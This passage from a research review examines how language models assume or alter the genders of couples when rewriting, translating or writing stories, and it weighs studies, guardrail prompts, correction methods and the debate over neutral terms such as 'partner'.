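Swapping the genders is itself a rewriting task, and Kotek and colleagues recorded errors about couples from several models, including GPT-4o. In a check of 50 rewrites, the gender of the narrator's partner was always as intended, but the narrator's was clear and correct in only 92%, which is unsurprising because "I" shows no gender. Researchers who use a model to create matched texts should check the genders of both partners before testing anything else.

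### Retests on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Stewart and Mihalcea's test on current machine translation systems. No title in the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026), where such a paper would fit, mentions couples.

The products have since changed. In the same proceedings, Michal Měchura notes that Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple have all added features for rewriting translations into different genders or forms of address. These features are most useful when the source is ambiguous, so they may do little for an unambiguous sentence like "la abogada besó a su esposa". Other gender errors have persisted. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) found that every system it tested, including language models, preferred masculine forms when translating gender-neutral Basque words for occupations. But this preference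 for men doesn't show whether the same systems would now translate "her wife" correctly.

A retest would take little work, because Stewart and Mihalcea published their data and code. The scoring would need one change, a separate count for "their". Under the original rule, "the lawyer kissed their wife" would presumably count as an error, because "their" does not match the gender of "abogada". That translation is less faithful than "her wife", but it does not turn the lawyer into a man.

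*Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (Prama, Fudolig and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer equivalent for relationship recognition. The researchers took 475 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice and produced four versions of each, one for each gender pairing. They asked four newer models whether the relationship was romantic and whether the post described abuse. The table gives the percentage of posts that each model classified as romantic. The last column is the average for same-gender pairs minus the average for different-gender pairs. The paper names the GPT model inconsistently, so its exact version is unclear.

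| Model | Two women | Two men | Woman writing about a man | Man writing about a woman | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 73.4 | 79.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 84.1 | −0.3 |
| GPT | 88.8 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 88.6 | +0.2 |
| Grok 3 | 89.7 | 89.5 | 90.8 | 89.7 | −0.6 |

None of the models was much worse at recognising same-gender couples. Llama 4 recognised two women least often and two men most often, so its average for same-gender couples was less than a point below its average for different-gender ones. All four versions matter because the result for two women, taken alone, would look like the bias that Sancheti and colleagues found. The difference seems to come from a lower rate for women, not from an assumption about couples.

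This is encouraging, but the task was easier than the one with film dialogues. People who ask for relationship advice often state the relationship by writing "my girlfriend" or "my husband", whereas the models in the earlier test had to infer it from a conversation. The result therefore does not show that newer models would do equally well on the film dialogues. Oddly, the Gemini figures for two women and two men are identical to two decimal places on all ten questions in the study, which may be a copying error.

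Whether the partners shared a gender did affect some models' answers about abuse. On average, Llama 4 classified 38% of posts as describing abuse when the partners shared a gender and 31% when they did not. The difference was less than 2 points for GPT, and there was none for Grok. Prama and colleagues emphasise that models were less likely to recognise abuse by women, but they also found in a regression that the pairing had a significant effect for Llama and GPT, beyond the separate effects of each person's gender. A model can therefore identify same-gender couples as readily as others and still judge the same behaviour differently. The researchers had no expert labels for the posts, so it is unclear whether Llama 4 identified too much abuse in same-gender couples or too little in the others.

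## The couples that models write by default

A model that writes a love story has to invent both people, so its stories show which couples it produces when the prompt doesn't specify one. This matters for rewriting because a model that changes "my husband" to "her husband" has assumed the speaker is a woman, which isn't in the source. Free writing is the simplest way to see what a model assumes when such details are missing.

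Free writing cannot show how often rewrites go wrong, though, because a story about a man and a woman has no source to contradict. Unlike a story prompt, the ticket note fixes one partner's gender and includes wording the model can copy. A model that invents only different-gender couples could therefore still rewrite the note correctly by writing "the writer's husband", and a model that invents all kinds of couples could still write "her husband" because the phrase is so common.

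### Love stories about a nurse

In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, for a very short, realistic love story about a nurse, without giving names or genders. In four further conditions, Rios-Sialer also supplied the story's opening words, and the model continued from them. One opening was "At the altar, the nurse and", and the other three added "his partner", "her partner" or "their partner" to it. The model wrote 201 stories in each condition.

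Three LLM judges (Claude Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered four yes-or-no questions about every story, and had to answer "no" if the story was ambiguous. The scores below are the average share of "yes" answers.

| Words supplied | Nurse is a woman | Nurse is a man | Different-gender couple | Same-gender couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.726 | 0.017 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 0.917 | 0.023 | 0.949 | 0.033 |
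| ... "his partner" | 0.116 | 0.867 | 0.683 | 0.199 |
| ... "her partner" | 0.992 | 0.007 | 0.992 | 0.007 |
| ... "their partner" | 0.791 | 0.035 | 0.899 | 0.007 |

When no words were supplied, no judge found a same-gender couple in any of the 201 stories. The nurse was nearly always a woman called Sarah, and her partner was a man called Marcus. The score of 0.726 for a female nurse is probably too low, because the judges had to look for a character described as "the nurse", and some stories show Sarah working in intensive care without calling her that.

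The software did not always take the likeliest word here, so the model itself must have given same-gender couples a very low probability.

The word "partner" did not make same-gender couples more likely when the nurse was a woman, and "their partner" had little effect either. The model usually treated "their" as referring to both members of the couple and still wrote about a man and a woman.

Only "his partner" changed the couples much. The same-gender score rose to 0.199, or about 40 stories, although the judges' scores ranged from 0.164 for Claude Opus to 0.244 for Gemini. Rios-Sialer concludes that the model associates male nurses with same-sex relationships. That may be right, but the result could also have another explanation. The model usually gives the nurse a male partner, and if it sometimes kept Marcus after "his" had made the nurse a man, the story would be about two men even if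 the model didn't associate male nurses with same-sex relationships.

Repeating the experiment with a mechanic could distinguish between these explanations. By default, the model presumably writes a mechanic as a man with a female partner. If it tends to keep the partner female even when the mechanic is a woman, "the mechanic and her partner" should produce more couples of two women.

### Nurses who stop being men

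The phrase "the nurse and his partner" makes the nurse a man, but some stories then made the nurse a woman. Rios-Sialer prints nine of them, about 4.5% of the stories in that condition. In eight, Sarah is the nurse, and Marcus meets her as a patient or a patient's relative. One story opens with the statement that the nurse and his partner "would never have met", then turns to Sarah, who works nights at the hospital.

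A default can therefore override a stated cue, but most of these stories are better evidence of a stereotype about nurses than about couples. The opening words didn't specify the partner's gender, so the model could have written a different-gender couple without changing the nurse's gender. It could have given the male nurse a wife, as it did in most of the other stories.

In one of the nine stories, the model continued the opening with the name Marcus, so the text read "the nurse and his partner, Marcus", which describes two men. It then introduced Sarah as the nurse who had sat with Marcus when he was ill, and the couple became a man and a woman. This is the closest the experiment comes to the rewrite that gave Eli Thompson a husband and the pronoun "her". But it is a single story, and the stereotype that nurses are women could have produced it without any assumption about couples.

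The 4.5% figure would be a poor estimate for rewriting. The only gender cue in these stories was one "his" in an eight-word opening, whereas a source text may repeat a person's gender many times, and the model is asked to keep the text's facts.

### How many same-gender couples to expect

A story about a man and a woman is unremarkable by itself, so the result needs a comparison with real nurses. Rios-Sialer estimates that at most 16% of nurses' couples are same-gender. The calculation uses a study in which 41.8% of male nurses and 12.0% of female nurses identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual, and a workforce that is about 13% male:

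(0.418 × 0.13) + (0.120 × 0.87) ≈ 0.16

Rios-Sialer calls this a ceiling because no federal survey of American nurses records sexual orientation, and the percentages, which are the highest in the peer-reviewed literature, come from nurses who chose to take part. For comparison, 9.3% of American adults identified as LGBTQ+ in a 2024 Gallup survey. The true figure for couples is probably lower still, because many bisexual people have a partner of a different gender.

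The model's default is narrow even if the real share is far below 16%. A model that wrote same-gender couples 1.5% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of producing none in 201 stories.

In the "his partner" stories, dividing the same-gender score by the male-nurse score (0.199 ÷ 0.867) suggests that about 23% of the male nurses had a male partner. This is well below the 41.8% in the calculation, so the rise after "his" is not clearly an exaggeration. The 0.7% figure after "her partner" is harder to justify because it is so far below the ceiling of 12%.

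### Why models name minority orientations when asked

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. The researchers gave four models only a name, such as Juan, and asked them to describe the person. The models overwhelmingly described these people as gay, lesbian or bisexual. GPT-4o mini described only 7% of people with men's names and 10.6% of those with women's names as heterosexual.

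| Model | Commonest answer for men's names | Commonest answer for women's names |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Homosexual (88.8%) | Bisexual (68.8%) |
| GPT-4o mini | Homosexual (60.0%) | Bisexual (89.4%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Homosexual (79.6%) | Bisexual (80.8%) |
| Command R+ | Homosexual (77.4%) | Homosexual (81.2%) |

The prompts explain much of the difference. Rios-Sialer asked for a love story and did not mention orientation. Wang and colleagues asked for a 200-word description that had to include the person's sexual orientation, along with their religion, politics and other details. The model then had to fill in a form that offered "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual".

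Wang and colleagues acknowledge that listing the options may have made some answers more likely. Two of the three options were minority orientations, so a model choosing at random would pick one of them 67% of the time. GPT-4o mini did so roughly 90% of the time, so the list cannot fully explain its answers.

They suggest two other causes. People who rate answers during training may prefer inclusive ones, and online text may mention orientation more often when the person is not heterosexual. The second cause could have a large effect. As an invented example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 people are heterosexual, and that writers mention orientation for 1% of them and for half of the other 100. The text would then give the orientation of 9 heterosexual people and 50 others, so about 85% of the people whose orientation appears would not be heterosexual. A model trained on such text could learn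 to write "bisexual" when it has to name an orientation and still write about couples like Sarah and Marcus when it doesn't.

*QueerGen* (Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink, 2026) describes the same pattern using the linguistic concept of markedness. People take the unmarked word "wedding" to mean the wedding of a man and a woman, and they mark other weddings with an extra word, as in "same-sex wedding".

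Sosto and colleagues tested how labels for sexuality and gender identity affect models. They had 14 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, complete 3,100 sentences with a single word each. The sentences described people such as a cousin or a neighbour with no label, a label such as "lesbian" or "transgender", or a label such as "heterosexual" or "cisgender".

The completions for the two labelled groups were more similar to each other than to the completions for people with no label. On a scale from 0 (the same words in the same proportions) to 1 (no overlap), the labelled groups differed from each other by 0.39, and each differed from the unlabelled group by about 0.60. Labelling somebody "heterosexual" therefore seems to produce different text from leaving the person unlabelled, although most readers would assume that the unlabelled person is heterosexual. Part of the gap may be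 due to sample size, because each labelled group had at least ten times as many completions as the unlabelled group.

This fits the explanation based on how often people mention orientation, but it provides little direct evidence about couples. None of the sentences mentions a partner, and Sosto and colleagues scored how positive, respectful, toxic and varied the completions were, not the gender of anyone's spouse.

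Wang and colleagues' results also leave the partner's gender open. When given only a woman's name, GPT-4o mini never described her as homosexual. The women it described as bisexual could have husbands, so its answers are compatible with stories in which every woman marries a man.

The models also answered differently when the prompt named a group instead of a person. All four made at least 98% of "Baby Boomers" heterosexual, and Command R+ made 90% of White people heterosexual. Any preference these models show for minority orientations therefore depends on the prompt.

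The love stories are the better guide to how models rewrite texts. Someone who wants the ticket note turned into a report doesn't ask about orientation, and the model has no form to fill in. As in a love story, the model indicates the couple's genders only in passing, so a model that readily describes people as gay on request may still change "my husband" to "her husband".

### Weddings written by people

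*When Stereotypes GTG* found that people also default to a man and a woman when they continue a wedding story. The researchers also tested whether a model's predictive-text suggestions could change this default. They analysed stories that 414 people wrote on their phones, using a keyboard built for the study. The keyboard suggested up to three next words to 340 of them and none to the other 74.

Each participant continued seven short stories, one of which began "Joe was happy to be marrying" or "Sherry was happy to be marrying". Llama 2, an open model from Meta, provided the suggestions. The researchers had instructed it to steer each wedding story towards either a man or a woman as the other partner. Another model then labelled the partner's gender in the finished stories, and its labels agreed well with human readers' labels on a sample of the study's stories.

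The table shows the percentage of couples who were same-gender, counting only stories that made the partner's gender clear. The percentages are calculated from the ratios the researchers report.

| Suggestions | Joe marries a man | Sherry marries a woman |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 15% |
| For a different-gender couple | 8% | 11% |
| For a same-gender couple | 25% | 41% |

Suggestions for a different-gender couple changed little. Suggestions for a same-gender couple had more effect, but most couples were still a man and a woman. Participants were more likely to reject these suggestions for Joe than for Sherry.

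The increase was statistically significant for Sherry but not for Joe. That doesn't show that the suggestions had no effect on stories about Joe, because the comparison group was small. The reported statistics imply that only 29 people wrote about Joe without suggestions, so the 8% is probably two stories.

The researchers conclude that removing the bias from a model's suggestions would not remove it from the stories. If the model suggested each kind of couple equally often, and the effect were linear between the two conditions, about 17% of Joe's weddings and 26% of Sherry's would be same-gender. The calculation assumes each writer sees suggestions of only one kind. A real keyboard might offer "his" and "her" side by side, and people might choose the same-gender option even less often.

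Someone who rejects a suggestion in their own story does nothing wrong, and an even split would not match real weddings. Resistance to suggestions matters more when people check a model's work. The experiment did not include proofreading, but a reader who expects a man and a woman may well overlook a mistaken "her husband" in a report.

People's default to different-gender couples also looks less rigid than the model's, at least for women. In the stories people wrote unaided, Sherry married a woman in about 15% (6 of 40), while Claude 3.5 Haiku made "the nurse and her partner" a same-gender couple in 0.7% of stories. The order reverses for men, with Joe marrying a man in 8% of the unaided stories and the model making "the nurse and his partner" a same-gender couple in 19.9%. The tasks differ and there were few human stories, so only the large difference for women deserves much attention.

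### When the prompt names both genders

Newer models seem to keep a same-gender couple when the prompt clearly asks for one. For *Safe but scripted*, Lai (2026) collected 120 short texts about everyday romance from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Each of the ten prompts had a version for two men, one for two women, and one for a man and a woman. Lai found no overt bias, such as downgrading a couple's relationship.

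This result contrasts with the stories in which the nurse did not remain a man, but the task was easier. The prompt specified the couple, whereas the nurse's gender depended on a single "his". The sample is also small, so finding no errors in 80 texts about same-gender couples is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 4%. And because the prompts specified both partners' genders, the texts cannot show which couple these models would write by default.

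Lai found that the models wrote a different stock story for each kind of couple. Two women gave each other emotional support, two men planned a future together, and a man and a woman had a traditional romance. A model could fall back on these stories when asked to make a text more detailed or warmer. For example, it might expand a note about two wives by inventing a scene in which one comforts the other.

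## Ways to reduce the error, and the dispute over neutral wording

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the faulty versions of the texts about Eli, Emma and Kelsey, but they could also rewrite a text about a couple without guessing anyone's gender. Kotek and colleagues print three such rewrites.

In the most useful rewrite, Gemini changed a customer's "my husband" to "their husband", which keeps the husband's gender and leaves the customer's open. GPT-4o did equally well with a narrator whose partner, Parker, wants to go skydiving. It changed the narrator to "an individual" with "their partner, Parker", and neither the original nor the rewrite specifies either person's gender. In the third rewrite, the "local resident" who is marrying Joselyn announces "their engagement". This also avoids a guess, but the printed part of the rewrite omits the narrator's "my wife", so only the name suggests that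 Joselyn is a woman.

In each case the model introduced the narrator with a neutral noun and then used "their". This is slightly ambiguous, because "their engagement" could refer to the resident or to the couple. In a longer text about two people, readers might lose track of who did what, so it would be better to repeat "the resident" now and then.

The models clearly had the necessary wording available in April 2025. They just didn't use it reliably.

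### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest remedy is a guardrail, an instruction in the prompt on how to avoid gender errors. Sitaram and colleagues at Microsoft wrote one for each of 42 languages and dialects using participatory design, in which speakers of each language helped shape its instructions.

The researchers began with Microsoft's style guides for inclusive writing. They asked ten native speakers of each language to rate their agreement with the guide from 1 to 5 and invited comments. Average agreement was 4.2, compared with 4.7 for English. German speakers were more divided, with averages of 3.7 for Germany and 3.8 for Switzerland. Some of them objected to the gender asterisk, as in "Kolleg\*innen" for colleagues of any gender, because the main regulatory body for German has not accepted it. The revised German guardrail therefore recommends the asterisk only if the user has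 already written one. It also instructs the model to use the pronouns a real person prefers.

The test of the guardrails used transcripts of 20 invented meetings in each language. GPT-4o generated the transcripts and native speakers corrected them. GPT-4o then summarised every transcript twice, once with the guardrail and once without. In 27 of the languages, three native speakers rated the summaries.

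| Human ratings, averaged over languages | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that assumed a gender | 70% | 24% |
| Summaries that got a stated gender wrong | 26% | 14% |
| Quality, from 0 to 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The guardrails reduced assumptions in 96% of the languages but reduced mistakes in only 54%. Mistakes became slightly more common in Spanish, Hungarian, Dutch and Ukrainian, and much more common in Russian, so the average across languages is a poor guide to any one of them. With 20 meetings per language, a single summary changes a language's rate by five percentage points.

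The starting rate of 70% is also unusually high because both prompts asked for every participant's gender, so the guardrail was partly counteracting another instruction. Someone who wants the ticket note turned into a report doesn't ask for anyone's gender, so the model may guess less often to begin with, and the guardrail would have fewer guesses to remove.

Human raters were essential to this result because GPT-4o, used as a judge, agreed poorly with them (kappa was 0.42 for assumptions and 0.14 for mistakes). In Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, its ratings showed fewer mistakes with the guardrails, while the human raters found more. A developer who relied on the judge would have released the Russian guardrail as an improvement. The judge's kappa for quality was only 0.03, and its choice between two summaries depended on their order.

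The study did not test couples separately. Its invented conversations took place in hospitals, schools and workplaces and among friends, and the researchers did not vary the gender of anybody's spouse. A model might follow the guardrail for a colleague of unknown gender and still write "her husband" for the author of a note. The large drop in assumptions is a good reason to try a guardrail on texts about couples, but we can't tell from it how well one would work.

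The wording of the instruction would matter too. If models write "her husband" because the phrase is familiar, telling them not to make assumptions may have little effect. A rule about the words themselves would apply whether the model is making an assumption or repeating a familiar phrase. Such a rule could read, "Use a gendered word for a person only if the source gives that person's gender. A spouse's gender does not count. Keep 'husband' and 'wife' where the source uses them." Nobody appears to have tested such a rule. Sitaram and colleagues themselves warn that guardrails can increase misgendering and advise developers to test them in each application.

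### Correcting the text afterwards

A developer can instead let the model write freely and then correct the text in a second step. Hossain and colleagues tested this in 2024 with GPT-4, now a very old model. GPT-4 edited passages, mostly single sentences, that language models had written about transgender and non-binary public figures. Each request included the person's profile, which specified the correct pronouns and gendered words.

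GPT-4 corrected the misgendering in 97% of its edits and made unnecessary changes in 4.6%. A simpler program that replaced words from a list corrected it in 78.7% and made unnecessary changes in 28.1%. The program replaced words without regard to meaning. In one sentence, the writer disagreed with people who think of the model Andreja Pejić as a man. The program replaced "man" with "woman", so the edited sentence meant that she is not a woman. GPT-4 handled that sentence correctly, but its unnecessary changes could be drastic. When it edited a sentence about a missionary born in 1846, it added a sentence about the actor Elliot Page and the film *Juno*.

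These results cover only passages that people had already identified as misgendering someone. Finding such passages was much harder. Of 1,032 passages written by language models, 263 misgendered the person. GPT-4 found 80.6% of these (about 212), but it also flagged about 284 passages that were already right, so only 42.7% of the passages it flagged were real cases. If it edited the ones it found as well as it edited the whole set, the two steps together would correct about 78% of the 263 (0.806 × 0.97), but GPT-4 could also damage the 284 passages it had flagged wrongly.

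For the ticket note, the method fails earlier, because nobody has written a profile of the narrator that an editor could use to check the "her" in "her husband". The only evidence in the note is the mention of a husband, which may be what led to the guess. A more capable model would have the same difficulty, since the note doesn't state the narrator's gender.

The editor needs a rule for unknown genders. One suggestion from Hossain and colleagues' survey of gender-diverse people was that models should use names or default to neutral pronouns when necessary. The rewrite can then be judged against the original note instead of a profile. If the note doesn't give the writer's gender, "her" is an error even if the writer is a woman.

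### Asking, keeping the "I" and checking

Three other methods need no database of people's genders, and each suits a different situation.

| Method | Result for the ticket note | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | "His husband" or "her husband", whichever is right | The user has to disclose a gender, and may not be the narrator |
| Keep the first person | "My husband" | The user may need a third-person report |
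| Compare gender words before and after | "Their husband" or "the writer's husband" | Software has to work out whom each word describes |

If a man leaves his gender out of a note, the model can get "his husband" right only by asking. However, the user may be a colleague or an editor who would make the same guess as the model. A man who answers honestly also reveals that he has a husband to software that may store this information. *He/She/They/Ze*, a philosophy paper, argues against gendered pronouns in general on similar grounds, because they often make people choose between deceiving others and disclosing their gender identity or sexual orientation. Offering "leave it open" as an answer would largely meet this objection.

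A stored answer can also become wrong when the setting changes. Some of Hossain and colleagues' respondents wanted different pronouns in different settings, such as "they" in general company and a newer pronoun like "xe" among LGBTQ+ people. A model may also fail to use the right pronoun even when it has been given one. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tested whether models keep to the pronoun a prompt specifies, and even the stronger ones sometimes replaced it. The models kept to "he" and "she" most reliably, "they" less reliably and the newer pronouns least reliably.

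Keeping the first person works well for a change of tone, where the user probably expects "I" to stay. The model then doesn't need a gendered pronoun for the writer, but it can still add a gender in other ways, as in the joke about making "an honest man" of Kelsey's future spouse. For a news report, the model can quote the writer directly: "My husband forgot the tickets," the writer explained. GPT-4o kept "they" for Mrs. Thompson in a quotation but changed it to "she" elsewhere. That is only one example, but a model that copies a sentence word for word has little room to alter anyone's gender.

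Another idea is to hide the cue by changing "husband" to "spouse" before the model sees the note, then restoring the word afterwards. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of how sexual orientation and religion affect models' answers to medical questions, argues against relying on a similar remedy. Details about a patient's identity often matter for care, and models can infer them anyway from hints such as family history. Hiding the word might work for the ticket note, which contains no other hint, but a longer note would probably contain some. If the software failed to restore the word, the final text would say "spouse" instead of "husband".

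The third method in the table is to list every person in the source and in the rewrite, with the words that give their gender. Suppose the model has written "Her husband forgot the tickets, so she drove back for them."

| Person | Gender words in the note | Gender words in the report | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | None | her, she | Replace with neutral wording |
| Husband | husband | husband | None |

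A crude version needs only a word list to flag any gendered word in the rewrite that does not occur in the source. In the extracts that Kotek and colleagues print, it would catch all three faulty rewrites, because "her" is new in Eli's text, "his" in Emma's and "man" in Kelsey's. The LLM judge in ProText would have passed all three if it followed its instructions.

The crude check would miss some errors. If the ticket note also mentioned Emma and "her suitcase", the word "her" would already be in the source, and the program would miss "her husband". It would also flag harmless words, such as "he" where the source says "husband", or "husband" where the source calls Regina's spouse "him". Hossain and colleagues saw this pattern when they used a word list to compare passages with people's profiles. The word list caught 90.5% of the model-written passages that misgendered someone, but only 31.6%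 of the passages it flagged were real cases.

Checking each person separately would avoid these problems if software could reliably tell whom each word describes, but GPT-4 sometimes got this wrong in Hossain and colleagues' detection test. Texts about couples will probably be among the hardest to check automatically because they nearly always mention at least two people.

For now, the most practical approach is probably to use a word list to flag suspicious words and let the user decide. In *Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation*, Piergentili (2026) describes working with an Italian e-learning company on software that makes texts gender-neutral. Interviews with people in different roles there also pointed towards tools that explain their suggestions and leave the user in control.

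### When "wife" becomes "partner"

Neither "their husband" nor "their partner" specifies the writer's gender, but only "their husband" keeps what the writer said about the spouse. The difference matters most when the source makes clear that a couple is the same gender, as in "I'm a mum of two, and my wife cooked tonight."

| Rewrite | What happens to the couple |
|---|---|
| Her wife cooked | Both women remain visible |
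| Their wife cooked | The wife remains a woman, but the writer's gender is lost |
| Her partner cooked | The writer remains a woman, but the wife's gender is lost |
| His wife cooked | The couple becomes a man and a woman |

"Her partner cooked" is not false, but readers who assume that couples are a man and a woman will imagine a male partner, just as some of the strangers in Land and Kitzinger's telephone recordings answered "partner" with "he". The rewrite adds no heteronormative assumption, but it removes the word that would have corrected readers who make one.

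Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a missing word counts as erasure only if the person alleging it can name an undesirable social pattern that the output reproduces. They discuss a summary of a news story about thieves who posed as police officers and robbed tourists in Edinburgh. The summary left out everyone's nationality, but they did not call this erasure because they could not identify a harmful pattern behind the omission.

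Changing "my wife" to "my partner" is harmful when the writer is a woman because people have long treated same-gender couples as less than married, or not mentioned them at all. The same change to a man's text loses the same information, but no comparable history makes that loss harmful. A summary may leave out a spouse who is irrelevant to its subject. The complaint applies when the summary still mentions the spouse and omits only the gender.

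Journalists had this argument about their own writing in 2013. The Associated Press (AP), whose style rules many American newsrooms follow, told its staff in a memo to generally call people in same-sex marriages "couples" or "partners". Reporters could use "husband" or "wife" in quotations, or if the people concerned had regularly used those words themselves (NLGJA, *AP Pronouncement on ‘Husband’ and ‘Wife’*, 2013). The AP's deputy standards editor, David Minthorn, defended the policy as an attempt to be "precise and accurate and neutral" (Salon, 2013).

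Critics replied that the policy was not neutral, because it applied a vaguer word to one group of married people. The National Lesbian & Gay Journalists Association asked for the same terms for everyone, and the AP changed its rules within about a week (NLGJA, 2013). The new entry accepts "husband" or "wife" for anyone in a legally recognised marriage, with "spouse" or "partner" if requested. CJR (2013), a journalism magazine, welcomed the change, arguing that married gay couples shouldn't need a different word for a spouse.

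The request at the end of that entry matters because couples disagree about these words. In HuffPost's *'Husband,' 'Partner,' 'Boyfriend'*, a gay man recalls that "partner" let him chat with taxi drivers in New Zealand without revealing his sexuality, and wonders whether "husband" is the bolder word. In an essay for A Practical Wedding, a woman explains that she says "wife" so that people notice she is queer, although her spouse strongly dislikes being a wife. The book *Same-sex marriage, context, and lesbian identity* (2015) examines how some of the first lesbians to marry in the United States used or avoided the word.

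Perez and Frost found in life-history interviews that some lesbian, gay and bisexual people described their relationship as part of who they were, and that being visible or invisible as a couple was one of the main themes. The interviews can't show how most couples feel, but they do show that the choice between "wife" and "partner" can be deliberate. A model should therefore keep the writer's word. Changing "partner" to "wife" would be a mistake even if the partner is a woman and the couple are married, since the writer may have wanted to keep that private.

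Piergentili's rules for neutral translation lead to much the same policy. A translation should express gender when the source supports it and leave it out otherwise. The cues to preserve include pronouns, titles and nouns such as "wife". Piergentili excludes names, partly because the gender they suggest can vary between countries ("Andrea" is usually a man in Italy and a woman in Germany). Under these rules, a text about Eli Thompson's husband would keep the word "husband" but would not call him "his husband" or "her husband" on the basis of Eli's name.

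The rules also allow for masculine words that refer to people in general, such as "fishermen" for a mixed group. When it is unclear whether such a word refers only to men, Piergentili prefers neutral wording, except when people use a gendered word for themselves. A cue may be several sentences away from the word it supports, so a model or checker has to consider the whole text. If the woman in the example mentions being a mum in her first paragraph and her wife in her fourth, a program that works one sentence at a time will find no evidence for "her".

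### "They" for people who use "he" or "she"

A separate objection applies to neutral pronouns. A rewrite that changes "she" to "they" for a transgender woman removes a pronoun that other people may often have refused to use for her. Kotek and colleagues acknowledge this problem for people who have explicitly asked for a gendered pronoun.

Scholars debated the broader question on *Scientific American*'s website after Abigail Saguy and Julie Williams proposed calling everybody "they". In *Actually, We Should Not All Use They/Them Pronouns*, Alex Hanna and three co-authors objected that gender is an important part of many transgender people's identity, and that actively avoiding it is itself a form of violence. They added that Bengali has no gendered pronouns, yet its speakers still ask questions to find out someone's gender and treat women as inferior.

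Saguy, Williams and colleagues replied in *We Should All Use They/Them Pronouns ... Eventually* that failing to give someone's gender is different from giving the wrong one. A student who says "Professor So-and-So" has not misgendered anyone. Saguy and colleagues defended neutral pronouns as a default and "they" for everyone as a long-term goal, but opposed deliberately misgendering anyone who has asked for a particular pronoun.

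For rewriting, the practical disagreement is smaller than the essays suggest. When the source says "she", the model should keep it, because the user has asked only for a new style. When the source gives no gender, even a reader who agrees with Hanna would have no stated pronoun to restore. A phrase such as "the writer" also avoids treating "they" as the person's chosen pronoun. The choice is harder when the user's account or an earlier message gives a gender that the text does not. Using it would respect the person's identity but might also add to a report something the writer had left out on purpose, so it makes sense to ask.

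Saguy and colleagues accept that avoiding gender can be wrong when people do it selectively. They describe a gender-nonconforming traveller at an American airport. The security officer thanked every other passenger with "sir" or "ma'am" but said only "Thank you" to this one. Being treated differently was stigmatising, even though the words were neutral.

Something similar happened in ProText. One source text praises a florist and asks for "his card". Gemini's humorous version calls the florist "they" and asks for the card of "this botanical wizard". A male hairdresser also became "they", as did a male web designer, whose job Kotek and colleagues assume has no strong gender stereotype. Kotek and colleagues found no case in which a model switched to gender-neutral wording for someone who fitted the stereotype for their job.

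If that pattern is general, models keep "she" for a woman who sells flowers but replace "he" with neutral wording for a man who does. Each rewrite looks harmless alone, and the unequal treatment appears only when someone compares them. The evidence is thin because the researchers give only three examples and no rate. Still, it suggests that models may use neutral wording to avoid an unexpected combination of gender and job, as well as to avoid guessing a person's gender.

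A man with a husband is another unlikely combination for a model biased toward couples made up of a man and a woman. It might write "his wife" for a man with a wife but "their partner" for a man with a husband, even if both sources are equally explicit. Neither rewrite would state a false gender.

### Counting what neutral wording removes

Existing scores would not reveal this. The ProText policy allows neutral pronouns everywhere, and its judge ignores nouns for partners, so a model that changed every "her wife" to "their partner" would have an error rate of zero. Sitaram and colleagues' quality score excludes gender errors by design, so their finding that guardrails did not reduce quality doesn't rule out that the summaries lost some uses of "husband" and "wife".

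Nobody appears to have measured how often models replace "husband" or "wife" with a neutral word, or whether they do it more often for same-gender couples. The nine papers on erasure that Liu and colleagues reviewed cover other subjects, such as non-binary identities, countries and cultures.

The measurement would be a small addition to a matched test with all four pairings of men and women. Each source text would state both partners' genders and use "husband" or "wife". Reviewers would count how many of the rewrites that still mention the spouse keep that word. They would do the same for each person's "he" or "she".

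Suppose a model keeps "husband" or "wife" in 90% of rewrites about different-gender couples and 70% of those about same-gender couples. That gap would be evidence of selective neutralising. If the model kept the word in 70% of rewrites for both groups, it would still lose facts, but it would treat the couples alike.

Anyone who tests a guardrail should report these figures next to the rate of false guesses. An instruction to avoid gender could easily make a model write "her husband" less often for the ticket note but "her partner" more often for the woman with a wife. This risk may have grown since 2025 if developers have trained newer models to prefer neutral wording, as the University of Washington's animal stories may suggest.
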